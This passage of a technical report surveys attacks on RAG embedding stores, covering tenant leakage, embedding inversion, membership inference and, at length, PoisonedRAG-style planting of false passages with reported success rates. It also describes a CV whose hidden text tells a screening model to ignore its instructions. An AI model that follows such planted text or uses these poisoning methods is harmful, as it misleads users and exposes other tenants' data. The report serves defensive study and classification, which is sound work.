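# Attacks on embedding stores in retrieval-augmented AI systems, and how they are classified

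## How a retrieval system stores and searches text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that the system fetches from a document store when the question is asked. Without retrieval, the model has only what it learned in training, which goes out of date and never included a company's private files. An organisation using RAG keeps documents such as handbooks, support tickets or patient notes outside the model and can change them at any time. IBM's *What are RAG vector databases?* explains that this changes the material the model can draw on without retraining the model.

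The document store is usually an embedding store, or vector database. It represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers and finds passages by comparing these lists. The store gives attackers an opening that a plain chatbot lacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker who can influence what the store holds, or what the search returns, can steer the answer without touching the model or the prompt that the user sees. An attacker who can only ask questions may still be able to extract protected text.

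### The write path

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) splits the process into an offline phase, which fills the store, and an online phase, which answers questions. A company's parental leave policy, saved as a PDF, will serve as an example for the offline phase.

A parser first extracts plain text from the file. This text may differ from what a person sees on the page. PhantomText Toolkit, one of the attacks that Xu and colleagues catalogue, hides its content in this loading step.

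Next, software cuts the text into chunks, which the system embeds and retrieves as single units. Chunk size is a compromise, because large chunks make the search imprecise and small ones lose their context. For its file-search tool, OpenAI documents a default of 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or part of a word), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. A 2,000-token policy document then becomes four chunks, and everything except its first and last 400 tokens is stored twice, so anyone removing a bad sentence from the middle has to find both copies.

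An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the text in a space where similar meanings lie close together. IBM compares this to geography, where "New York City" and "NYC" are different names with nearly the same coordinates. This is why, in IBM's example, a search for "smartphone" can also return passages about a "cellphone" or a "mobile device", even if the word "smartphone" never appears in them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Vector Database* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual length of an embedding as dozens to thousands of numbers, and OpenAI's default is 256.

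Finally, the database saves the chunk, its vector and optional labels, called metadata, as NVIDIA's *What is a Vector Database?* describes. The labels might record the owner, department or date. In a store that several customers share, they should also record the tenant, meaning the customer or group whose data must stay separate from everyone else's. AWS Labs' *Multi-tenant Security* recommends putting a tenant ID on every entry.

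The vector represents what the text is about, but it doesn't reliably record who wrote the text, who may read it or whether anyone checked it. That information is stored in the optional labels, so it is missing if nobody filled them in.

### The read path

Now an employee asks how many weeks of parental leave she gets. The same embedding model turns her question into a vector, and the retriever, the component that runs the search, compares that vector with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

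cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

In this formula, q is the vector of the question and d is the vector of a chunk. The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The fraction equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

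Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the whole retrieval step in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is:

R(q) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(dᵢ)) }, for i = 1 to N

E is the embedding model, σ is the similarity measure and N is the number of documents. The system scores every document against the query and keeps the k highest-scoring ones. Some systems use the dot product for σ without dividing by the vectors' lengths, so a vector can score higher just because it is longer. If every vector has length 1, the two measures give the same score.

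Scoring every stored vector is slow when the store is large. IBM mentions a store built on Wikidata with 120 million entries. To speed up the search, an approximate nearest-neighbour index groups or links similar vectors in advance, for instance by sorting them into clusters, so that a search examines only the vectors most likely to match. This sometimes misses a vector that an exhaustive search would have found.

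A metadata filter can limit the search to chunks with certain labels, such as the employee's own tenant. Some products apply the filter before the similarity search and others apply it after. The system then passes the top-k, the k most similar remaining chunks, to the model. OpenAI's tool passes on at most 20 by default. An attacker's planted passage must be in the top-k to reach the model.

The system then builds a prompt from the question, the retrieved chunks and its own instructions, and the model writes an answer. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and IBM notes that the model does not distinguish the question from the retrieved text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many attacks on language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Without that separation, the model may follow a sentence in a retrieved document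 as an instruction instead of using it as evidence. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary text.

Some systems add a semantic cache. When a new question is similar enough to a past one, the system reuses the old answer and skips most of these steps.

### A worked example in two dimensions

An example with two numbers per vector is enough to show where retrieval can go wrong. Suppose two companies share a store that returns k = 2 chunks per search, and the employee's question has the embedding (1, 0). Each document is short enough to fit in one chunk.

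| Document | Tenant | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave policy | her company | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 |
| B: staff handbook | her company | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 |
| D: leave policy | the other company | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 |

All the vectors have length 1 (for A, 0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1), so the bottom of the fraction is always 1. The score of A is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80, and the same calculation gives the other scores.

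With no filter, the search returns D and A. The other company's confidential policy is now in the prompt, and its terms may well appear in the answer. This happens without a break-in or a malfunction, because the search measures only closeness and D was the closest text to the question. *Securing the Agent* describes this failure in systems with many tenants, where the search returns one customer's data to another because it scores highest, and attributes it to treating relevance as if it were authorisation.

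With a filter on the tenant label, the search excludes D before choosing the top two and returns A and B. This result follows the guidance in Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* that tenants, and individuals within them, should draw only on data they have permission to use.

Suppose somebody plants a document P in the employee's own tenant. It states a false leave entitlement in words very close to the question, and its embedding, roughly (0.98, 0.20), scores 0.98. The filter correctly accepts P because it carries the right label. The search returns P and A, so P makes up half of what the model will read, and the genuine handbook, B, is left out. Raising k to 3 would bring B back, but P would still rank first.

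A vector search therefore checks only similarity, not permission or truth. Controlling permission requires a label and an enforced rule. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which studies layered defences for RAG, observes that a retrieval library such as FAISS does not track who owns a document or who may write one, so the surrounding system has to. Truth is harder to check. Even without an attacker, similarity search can return results that IBM describes as "technically close but contextually wrong", and neither the similarity score nor the tenant label reveals the error.

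### Four attacker positions

What an attacker can do to such a system depends mostly on what access they have. Four positions matter for an embedding store.

The most studied attacker is one who can add documents. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker adds one document for each question whose answer they want to corrupt, and the victim's system later indexes it with the rest. The attacker cannot edit or delete existing documents, or change the retriever, the language model or the user's question. They do not even use the name of the embedding model.

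*TriShieldRAG* assumes that anyone who can edit a shared wiki page or upload to a crowd-sourced collection can add documents to the store, even without insider access. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) adds web search and third-party data feeds, where nobody can strictly verify every document. These assumptions seem right for open collections, but much less obviously so for a store that three trusted employees maintain by hand. *ToxicRAG* explicitly leaves open whether any given deployment grants such access. Attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, is measured after the document is in the store, so a high rate doesn't show how likely an attacker is to get it there.

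An attacker who can only ask questions has the least access. They see only the answers, as any user does, but may still learn things from them. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, give the example of an attacker who questions a medical assistant to find out whether its index contains a particular diagnosis, and so learns something about a named patient even if the system never displays the record. Prior knowledge helps a great deal, and the paper separates attackers who have none from "informed" ones, who already know some of the stored documents or have seen earlier outputs.

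Someone who can read the stored vectors might be an insider or might have found a leaked copy of the database. IBM warns that an attacker can work backwards from a vector to infer what the text contained, even though a list of 256 numbers is not a copy of that text. Many stores keep the source text beside the vector, so a thief gets both and doesn't need to infer anything. The risk becomes important when an organisation has encrypted or removed the text and assumes that the vectors don't need protection.

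Attackers who can write vectors directly or run commands on the server have the most power. An attacker who can write to the index can choose the numbers in a vector, attach any text to them and label them with another tenant's name, whereas someone who adds a document has to compose a text whose embedding is close to that of the target question. Palanisamy and colleagues list tampering with a local index among the risks of systems that run on a user's own device. An attacker who controls the server can generally also read, alter or delete everything, or switch the service off.

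An attacker can hold more than one of these positions. The attacker in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* plants one document per target question and also queries the system, using the replies to check whether the document is working.

An attacker's access is also different from the attacker's knowledge, and the literature doesn't separate the two consistently. A black-box attack uses no access to the internals of the model under attack, while a white-box attack does, but papers differ on what counts as internals. For Arzanipour and colleagues, a white-box attacker may see the retriever's weights, the language model's parameters and the document embeddings. In *TriShieldRAG*, a white-box attacker knows the embedding model and can use its gradients to calculate which changes in wording would raise a planted passage's score. The paper calls such an attacker strictly stronger than a black-box one but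 does not test its defences against one, so its results hold only for black-box attackers.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security practitioners classify the harm from an attack by which of three properties it affects. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004) defines these properties for US federal agencies. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may access and disclose information. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and includes authenticity. Availability means timely and reliable access to and use of information.

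In the example, confidentiality is lost when D appears in the employee's results. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI lists the knowledge base of a RAG application among the things that this kind of attack can expose. Arzanipour and colleagues argue that a system has to protect the existence of a document as well as its contents, since in a hospital the mere presence of a file can reveal a diagnosis.

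Planting document P is an attack on integrity, though it fits the 2004 wording loosely because P neither modifies nor destroys any existing record. The 2025 taxonomy has a more suitable definition, in which an integrity violation forces a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's. Under this definition, a corrupted answer counts as a violation even when every original document is intact.

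Availability also means something slightly different in RAG. In an ordinary database, losing it suggests a crashed server. Xu and colleagues define an availability attack on RAG as one that makes the system refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions, which can happen while every machine is running normally. A planted document might lead the model to refuse, or it might cause what *Beyond Explicit Refusals* calls a soft failure, in which the system does not openly refuse but still fails the user.

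FIPS 199 has agencies separately rate the potential impact of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. It gives the example of public information, for which an agency might rate the impact of losing confidentiality as low, but that of losing integrity or availability as moderate. Similarly, a RAG system built on public web pages has few secrets to leak, but a false page in its store can still mislead users.

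## Published classifications, from OWASP to the academic surveys

Most companies first learn of these attacks from the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list published by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. It ranks the ten risks OWASP considers most serious in software built on large language models (LLMs), and does not sort them by confidentiality, integrity and availability. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. It has no legal authority, but auditors and corporate buyers treat its guidance as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents. Embedding stores first got their own entry in the 2025 edition, at number eight, and are at number nine in the August 2026 edition.

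### The 2025 entry

The five risks in OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* include unauthorised access, where weak controls expose embeddings or let the model disclose text that the user had no right to see. Cross-context leaks occur when several groups share a store and one group's data turns up in answers to another. Embedding inversion reconstructs a text from its vector. Data poisoning can come from insiders, prompts or unverified data suppliers, and OWASP includes accidental poisoning as well as deliberate attacks.

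The fifth risk, behaviour alteration, is an odd fit because OWASP's example involves no attack. A user says they feel overwhelmed by student debt. Without retrieval, the model responds with sympathy and suggests a repayment plan based on income, whereas with retrieval it gives correct but cold advice to repay quickly and cut other spending. "Knowledge conflict", which the entry groups with cross-context leaks, also involves no attack. It means that two sources contradict each other, or that the model keeps relying on its training despite newer retrieved text.

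The entry's example of poisoning is also doubtful. A job applicant uses white text on a white background in a CV to tell the model to ignore its instructions and recommend the candidate. A screening system indexes the CV, and the model later follows the hidden text. This is prompt injection, which already has its own entry at number one. The attack makes little use of the embedding store, since it could work just as well if a recruiter pasted the CV into a chatbot.

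### The 2026 entry

The 2026 version makes this distinction more sharply. Respan describes the entry as covering attacks that exploit the geometry of the embedding space and the mechanics of similarity search, many of which succeed without any instructions in the retrieved text. Document P from the worked example, which only states a false leave entitlement, fits that description, but the CV with the hidden command mostly doesn't.

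The entry also applies to more kinds of software. Respan and HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* both list RAG, the memory of AI agents, semantic caches and deduplication, in which software discards a text because it is too similar to one it already holds. The most detailed list of attacks comes from Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* ("Security issues of vector databases and embeddings"), part of a series on a Taiwanese developers' site. Eric checked the article in August 2026 against the entry's file in OWASP's GitHub repository, and names six kinds of attack:

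- leakage between tenants
- embedding inversion
- poisoning at retrieval time
- retrieval jamming
- membership inference
- poisoning of semantic caches and deduplication

The last three are absent from the 2025 text, while behaviour alteration and knowledge conflict are absent from Eric's list. Invicti, a company that sells application security tools, nevertheless describes the entry's scope as unchanged in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). That holds only in the loose sense that both editions deal with the same layer of the system. A company that tested its store against the five risks of 2025 could have missed half of the attacks on the newer list.

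Leakage between tenants has also become a subtler risk. In 2025 the concern was that one customer's text might appear in another's answer. SC Media, in a summary produced in partnership with OWASP, reports that attackers may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even when authentication works. According to HackerDNA, this is because many systems search the whole index before checking permissions, so the number of results, their scores and the response time can all reveal information about those documents.

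Suppose the system in the two-company store searches for the top two chunks and only then removes those the employee may not read. The search finds D and A, the system deletes D, and the employee gets one result where she expected two. She can guess, without seeing any of the other company's policy, that somebody else's document is very close to her question. Eric reports that OWASP therefore recommends putting the tenant restriction in the index query and having the server verify it.

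Some of the entry's examples are more conventional. According to HackerDNA, OWASP cites two software flaws, CVE-2025-64513 in the vector database Milvus and CVE-2025-69286 in RAGFlow, a system for building RAG applications. Both are authentication failures that have nothing to do with similarity, and each has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

The renumbering can mislead readers of older audits. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, "LLM08" changed from vector weaknesses to Hidden Context Exposure, and "LLM09" changed from Misinformation to vector weaknesses. Respan advises recording the edition with every finding.

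### How a vote and 6,639 incidents produced the ranking

Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, according to Respan, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail to classify, and DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes the classification as automated. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The project leads, quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), chose this split because they believe one noisy year of data should not overturn practitioners' judgement.

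The published accounts include the weights but not the formula. If the weights applied to ranks, a risk that came ninth in the vote and second in the incidents would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25. Misinformation roughly fits this example. Voters ranked it near the bottom, it ranked near the top in the incidents, and it finished seventh.

Prompt injection, by contrast, won the vote, but Invicti reports that the incident record alone would have put it outside the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defence effect", meaning that teams work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if voters had overestimated the risk, and the incident data can't show which explanation is correct.

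OWASP (2026) mentions thousands of incidents in its announcement of the new edition but doesn't break them down, and none of Help Net Security, Invicti, Respan or HackerDNA gives a count for the vector category, the one relevant to embedding stores. The count can't be inferred from the category's final position either. Under the same assumed formula, a risk that came ninth on both measures scores 9, and so does one that came tenth in the vote and sixth in the incidents.

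The entry fell from eighth to ninth because Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation overtook it, while Improper Output Handling dropped below it. This change in relative rank doesn't show that the risk has shrunk. The incident data also probably overrepresents attacks that exploit flaws in software products, such as the one in Milvus, because those are the flaws a vulnerability database records. A false page that somebody slips into a company's private wiki is not a product flaw, and the company has little reason to report it.

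### Overlaps within the OWASP list

The ten entries overlap. Data and Model Poisoning, number five in 2026, covers data corrupted during embedding or retrieval, so document P could fit equally well there or under the vector entry. Sensitive Information Disclosure, number two, lists embeddings, retrieved chunks and cache behaviour among the places where secrets leak. Agent memory falls under two documents, because OWASP assigns models that carry memory between sessions to a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications and advises people to read both.

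DCOD describes a three-ring diagram in the 2026 edition that partly explains this. The outer ring holds the entry points, which are prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring holds weaknesses that pass an attack on or amplify it, including vector weaknesses and excessive agency (giving an AI system more power to act than it needs). The centre holds the final harms, which are leaked data, runaway resource use and misinformation. P would cross all three rings, entering as poisoned data, reaching the model through similarity search and ending as a wrong answer about parental leave. Inversion fits less well, because a thief who has copied the database starts in the middle ring.

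A single entry can also combine problems that need different remedies, as a small experiment by Eric shows. Eric wrote three fictional refund policies for two tenants, Alpha and Beta, and asked the system how many days the refund window lasts. The system returned only the highest-scoring chunk.

| Policy | Refund window | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, genuine | 30 days | 0.716 |
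| Alpha, unreviewed | 180 days | 0.783 |
| Beta | 365 days | 0.805 |

When the store held Alpha's genuine policy and Beta's policy, an unfiltered search returned Beta's. With a tenant filter, the search returned Alpha's genuine policy first. Eric then added the unreviewed policy to Alpha's own data, alongside the genuine one, and the search returned the false figure of 180 days even with the filter on.

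Eric ran each of the four set-ups five times, but every run in a set-up reused the same search result, so the experiment provides only four observations and no success rate. The documents were written to resemble the question, without the optimisation that serious attackers use. Still, the result matches the worked example with documents D and P, and it means that a company can completely fix one problem listed under LLM09:2026 and remain vulnerable to another.

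### Sorting by stage, by technique and by objective

Academic surveys often start from the stages of the pipeline. Palanisamy and colleagues' offline and online phases can be used to classify attacks by where they strike, and a label can also name a single step, such as loading for PhantomText. Engineers can use these labels directly because each one identifies a component. The weakness of these labels is that many attacks touch two stages. P, for example, enters the store offline and has no effect until somebody asks about parental leave, possibly months later.

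MITRE ATLAS sorts by what the attacker does. MITRE is a US non-profit best known for ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques, and ATLAS is its counterpart for attacks on AI systems. Several of its techniques concern RAG:

- Gather RAG-Indexed Targets: finding out which sources a system indexes.
- Retrieval Content Crafting: writing text that a particular question will retrieve.
- RAG Poisoning: placing malicious content where the system will index it.
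- False RAG Entry Injection: hiding text inside one document so that the model takes it for a separate retrieved document.
- RAG Credential Harvesting: searching the indexed documents for passwords and keys.

ATLAS breaks an attack into steps, which suits investigators reconstructing an incident. It fits some attacks on confidentiality less well. For example, its membership inference technique covers the data a model was trained on. Inferring whether a file is in a store that changes every day is a related problem, but the evidence is different, and so is the remedy, because an operator can delete a file from a store far more easily than from a trained model.

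NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, groups attacks on generative AI by the attacker's objective. Three objectives, availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, correspond to the familiar security properties. The fourth, misuse enablement, means getting around the system owner's restrictions, for instance to obtain instructions for something dangerous. It mainly concerns the model's own behaviour and need not involve an embedding store.

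### One planted document under five labels

P contains no command to the model, and its author could only add documents.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where P belongs |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 | type of weakness | LLM08, under data poisoning, and arguably LLM04 (Data and Model Poisoning) |
| OWASP, 2026 | type of weakness | LLM09, under retrieval-time poisoning, and arguably LLM05 (Data and Model Poisoning) |
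| Palanisamy and colleagues | phase of the pipeline | enters offline, takes effect online |
| MITRE ATLAS | attacker's technique | Retrieval Content Crafting, then RAG Poisoning |
| NIST, 2025 | attacker's objective | integrity violation |

Some of these differences are harmless because the schemes answer different questions, but NIST and OWASP disagree about what counts as prompt injection. NIST discusses poisoning a RAG knowledge base as a form of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker reaches the model through material it reads. The 2026 OWASP entry separates attacks like P from prompt injection because they don't rely on the model following instructions. OWASP's distinction seems more useful for defenders, since a filter for hidden commands has some chance of catching the CV but almost none of catching P, which reads like ordinary company policy.

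Small changes to P also change its category in some schemes but not in others. If the attacker rewrites P so that the model refuses every question about leave, NIST's category changes from integrity to availability, while ATLAS still classifies it as RAG Poisoning because the attacker has still planted a document. If the attacker instead gets the same false entitlement into the semantic cache without adding a document, NIST still classifies the attack as an integrity violation, but removing it is a different task because searching the document store will turn up nothing.

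### Property, access and stage

No single label therefore describes an attack well enough to compare it with others. Three axes together describe it much better, and the rest of this report uses them for every case.

The first is the property harmed, which can be confidentiality, integrity or availability. Attacks are classified by their direct effect, so a document that makes the system refuse to answer counts as an attack on availability, even though planting it also corrupts the store's contents.

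The second is the access needed, meaning the weakest of the four attacker positions from which the attack is possible. The minimum matters because somebody who controls the server can carry out almost any attack, so knowing that server control is enough doesn't help a defender.

The third is the pipeline stage, meaning the point where the attacker intervenes, so P belongs to the write path. The wrong answer appears on the read path, but a reviewer could have stopped P on the write path, and the cleanup will have to happen there.

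| Attack | Property harmed | Access needed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | integrity | add documents | write path |
| Jamming | availability | add documents | write path |
| Embedding inversion | confidentiality | read stored vectors | storage |
| Membership inference | confidentiality | ask questions | read path, through the answers |
| Cache poisoning | integrity | ask questions | semantic cache |
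| Access-control failure | usually confidentiality | ask questions | search and metadata filter |

These are the typical cases, and the effects vary most in the last row. A missing tenant filter exposes text to an ordinary user whose question happens to match it, while a broken login check on the database itself may let an outsider read, change and delete everything, which harms all three properties.

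The table also leaves out what the attacker knows, such as which embedding model the system uses. That knowledge affects an attack's success rate more than its type, so it belongs with each experiment's results.

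## PoisonedRAG: planted passages that change one answer

Document P, the planted leave policy, corrupts the answer to one question and no others. In *PoisonedRAG*, released as a preprint in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, Zou, Geng and colleagues showed how to write such documents automatically and measured how often they work. The attack harms integrity, requires only the ability to add documents, and intervenes on the write path.

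The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then plants a few passages that should make the system give that answer. The attacker cannot read the store or query the language model. The passages could enter through a public source such as Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

### The 2023 attack on retrieval

An earlier attack solved half of the problem. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, wanted a passage that a retriever would return for many different questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. They looked for the passage a that maximises the average similarity to a set of sample questions:

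a = argmax over a′ of (1/|Q|) × Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a′)

Here Q is the set of sample questions, E_q is the model that embeds questions and E_p is the model that embeds passages. The search starts from an ordinary passage of 50 tokens. At each of 5,000 steps, it picks one token and uses the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacement would raise the average most. The search requires white-box access to the retriever and produces mostly gibberish. To reach a wider range of questions, the attacker sorts the sample questions into clusters and creates one passage for each cluster.

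The results varied widely between retrievers. A single planted passage reached the top 20 results for 84.2% of test questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, when the retriever was Contriever, which is trained on unlabelled text. The figure was 0.5% for a version of Contriever with further training on labelled search data, although 50 passages raised it to 80.9%. For DPR, which was trained on labelled question-passage pairs, 50 passages achieved only 18.8%. With 500 passages, planted text reached the top 20 for at least half of the questions on every retriever in that comparison.

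Passages written to target Contriever also worked on unfamiliar subjects, reaching the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions about finance. But they hardly worked on other retrievers. Even passages written for one version of Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on the other, so an attacker who guesses the wrong embedding model will almost always fail.

A planted passage can be retrieved without changing the answer. When Zou and colleagues tried this attack on a complete RAG system, planted passages made up 99% of the retrieved text, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 1% of the time.

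### The two conditions

PoisonedRAG requires each planted passage to meet two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, the passage must be among the top-k results for the target question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the target answer when it reads that passage alone. The generation condition is stricter than the attack needs, since the model will usually read other passages too, but a passage that fails alone is unlikely to succeed alongside others.

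The two conditions can conflict. A passage that just repeats the question would be easy to retrieve but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues avoid this by building the passage from two pieces, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means joining one text to the next. S gets the passage retrieved, and I contains the false answer.

To write I, the attacker asks a language model for a text of about 30 words that would support the target answer. They then give a model the text and the target question. If the model doesn't give the target answer, they ask for another text, up to 50 times. GPT-4 needed an average of 1.2 to 2.7 queries per passage. The attacker can do all this on their own account, without access to the victim's model.

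The black-box and white-box versions differ only in S. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and uses the target question as S, since no other text is closer to the question. A planted leave policy would open by asking how many weeks of parental leave an employee gets, and then state the false figure. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and starts from the question, swapping tokens much as in the 2023 attack until the whole passage scores as high as possible. This takes about 26 seconds per passage and makes the opening partly unreadable. An attacker who can write vectors directly to the store doesn't need S.

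On Natural Questions, the black-box attack worked best with both pieces. With S alone, it succeeded 3% of the time, although the passages were always retrieved. With I alone, it succeeded 69% of the time, because the retriever missed about half of the passages. With both, it succeeded 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, I alone succeeded 100% of the time, presumably because a text about the right people and places closely resembled those questions.

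### Success rates on the models of 2023

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with definite answers from each of three datasets and planted five passages per question. For each question, the retriever, Contriever by default, gave the model five passages. They tested eight language models: PaLM 2, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. All date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures below don't predict how a system built in 2026 would perform.

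| Dataset | Texts in the store | Correct answers without attack (PaLM 2) | Black-box success, eight models | White-box success, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 89–96% | 74–93% |

Attackers who knew the retriever gained little and sometimes did worse. Black-box passages, written without that knowledge, were already retrieved nearly every time. Zou and colleagues suspect that swapping tokens slightly damages a passage's meaning, while stating the question plainly may help the model connect it to the answer.

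The black-box attack also worked in a large store of 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, where it succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions. The success rate was lower against an AI agent that could run several searches before answering, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets.

Planted facts also worked better than planted commands. Zou and colleagues tested passages containing the target question and an instruction to output a chosen answer. These succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 97% for PoisonedRAG. Part of the gap arose because the retriever returned only about 73% of the command passages. Still, the result supports OWASP's decision to treat poisoning separately from prompt injection.

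A company that monitored the overall quality of its assistant would probably not notice the attack. Across 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, passages from the black-box attack appeared in the results for 0.3% and changed none of the answers.

### How far retrieval determines the answer

A model can ignore a passage that the retriever returns. The 97% figure is weak evidence of how often models do this, because the attack planted five passages and the retriever returned five. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five passages the model read were false, so it had almost no other retrieved text to use.

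A further experiment is more informative. Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted passages among the five and filled the other places with genuine ones. These are the success rates of the black-box passages:

| Dataset | 1 of 5 planted | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
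| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

The objection is right that retrieving a planted passage doesn't guarantee the attack will succeed, and a single planted passage failed about half of the time. But it is still a serious problem that one false passage can outweigh four genuine ones on about half of the questions. The genuine passages may also have been less help than their number suggests, because a passage can be on the right subject without containing the answer.

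The scoring method adds some uncertainty, because Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the reply. The automatic check recorded a success when GPT-4 replied that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in reality. When people judged the replies instead, the black-box attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions was 92% rather than 97%. The difference is modest, but it could be larger for models that more often mention a false claim in order to reject it.

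### One passage per question

Later attacks are designed to work without outnumbering the genuine passages. CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), plants only one text per question, which is easier to place and harder to spot. The paper reports that CorruptRAG outperformed existing attacks in experiments on several datasets.

An attack that plants a single passage has to make the model discount the other retrieved passages. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with an attack called AuthChain, which Tran and colleagues describe as a self-contained chain of evidence with signals of authority. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) cites the finding that one such document can work even on questions that require several facts, where a model would normally combine several sources.

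The planted document in *ToxicRAG* instead presents the false answer as a change in what is known and claims that several sources agree on it. A genuine passage then looks out of date rather than contradictory. The attacker checks each draft and revises those that fail to produce the target answer. The evaluation covers four language models and four retrievers. This approach would suit a leave policy especially well, since entitlements change and employees expect the newest version to apply.

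A more capable model may not resist this attack better. In the 2024 results, GPT-4 followed the planted passages on Natural Questions 97% of the time, compared with 88% for the much smaller Vicuna-7B. Operators want a RAG model to prefer retrieved text to its own training, especially when the text is newer, and the attack exploits that preference.

### Hybrid search and relevance checks

The experiments so far used only vector search. Many current systems combine it with keyword search. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this design mainstream. The usual keyword method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

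BM25 keyword search works well against gibberish passages. In the 2023 experiments, passages written against Contriever succeeded against BM25 on 0% of questions. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested attacks that plant two gradient-tuned documents and found that a simple mix of BM25 and vector search blocked all of them.

Mixing vector and keyword search helps because a passage found by both can outrank one found by only one. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common method, gives each passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each search and adds them up. A gibberish passage that comes first in the vector search but doesn't appear in the keyword results gets 1/61, or about 0.016. A genuine passage that comes tenth in both gets 2/70, or about 0.029, so it ranks higher.

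Keyword search could, however, help an attacker who uses the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, because its passages begin with the question and so contain every word in it. A passage that comes first in both searches scores 2/61, or about 0.033, the highest score possible.

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) supports this concern. In its experiments, most of the damage to BM25 rankings came from planted text that repeated words from the question. On 162 long queries about scientific claims, two randomly chosen words from each query were enough to expose hybrid search to the planted text in 39.5% of cases. That figure is for retrieval, and the share of wrong answers could be much lower. Hybrid search therefore seems to defend well against passages tuned to one embedding model, but poorly against passages that repeat words from the question.

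Many systems also have a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages by comparing each one with the question more closely. Rerankers judge relevance, so a planted passage that answers the question directly can still rank highly. Zou and colleagues tested a related design called CRAG, in which a small model assesses the quality of the retrieved passages before the main model uses them. PoisonedRAG still succeeded in 70% to 82% of cases, though less often than against the basic system. The check was meant to catch irrelevant text, and the planted passages were on topic.

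### Perplexity, duplicates, paraphrasing and longer lists

Perplexity filtering looks for text that reads unnaturally. A language model goes through the text and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. If the n tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Fluent text has low perplexity and random strings have very high perplexity, so a filter can reject any passage whose perplexity is above a threshold.

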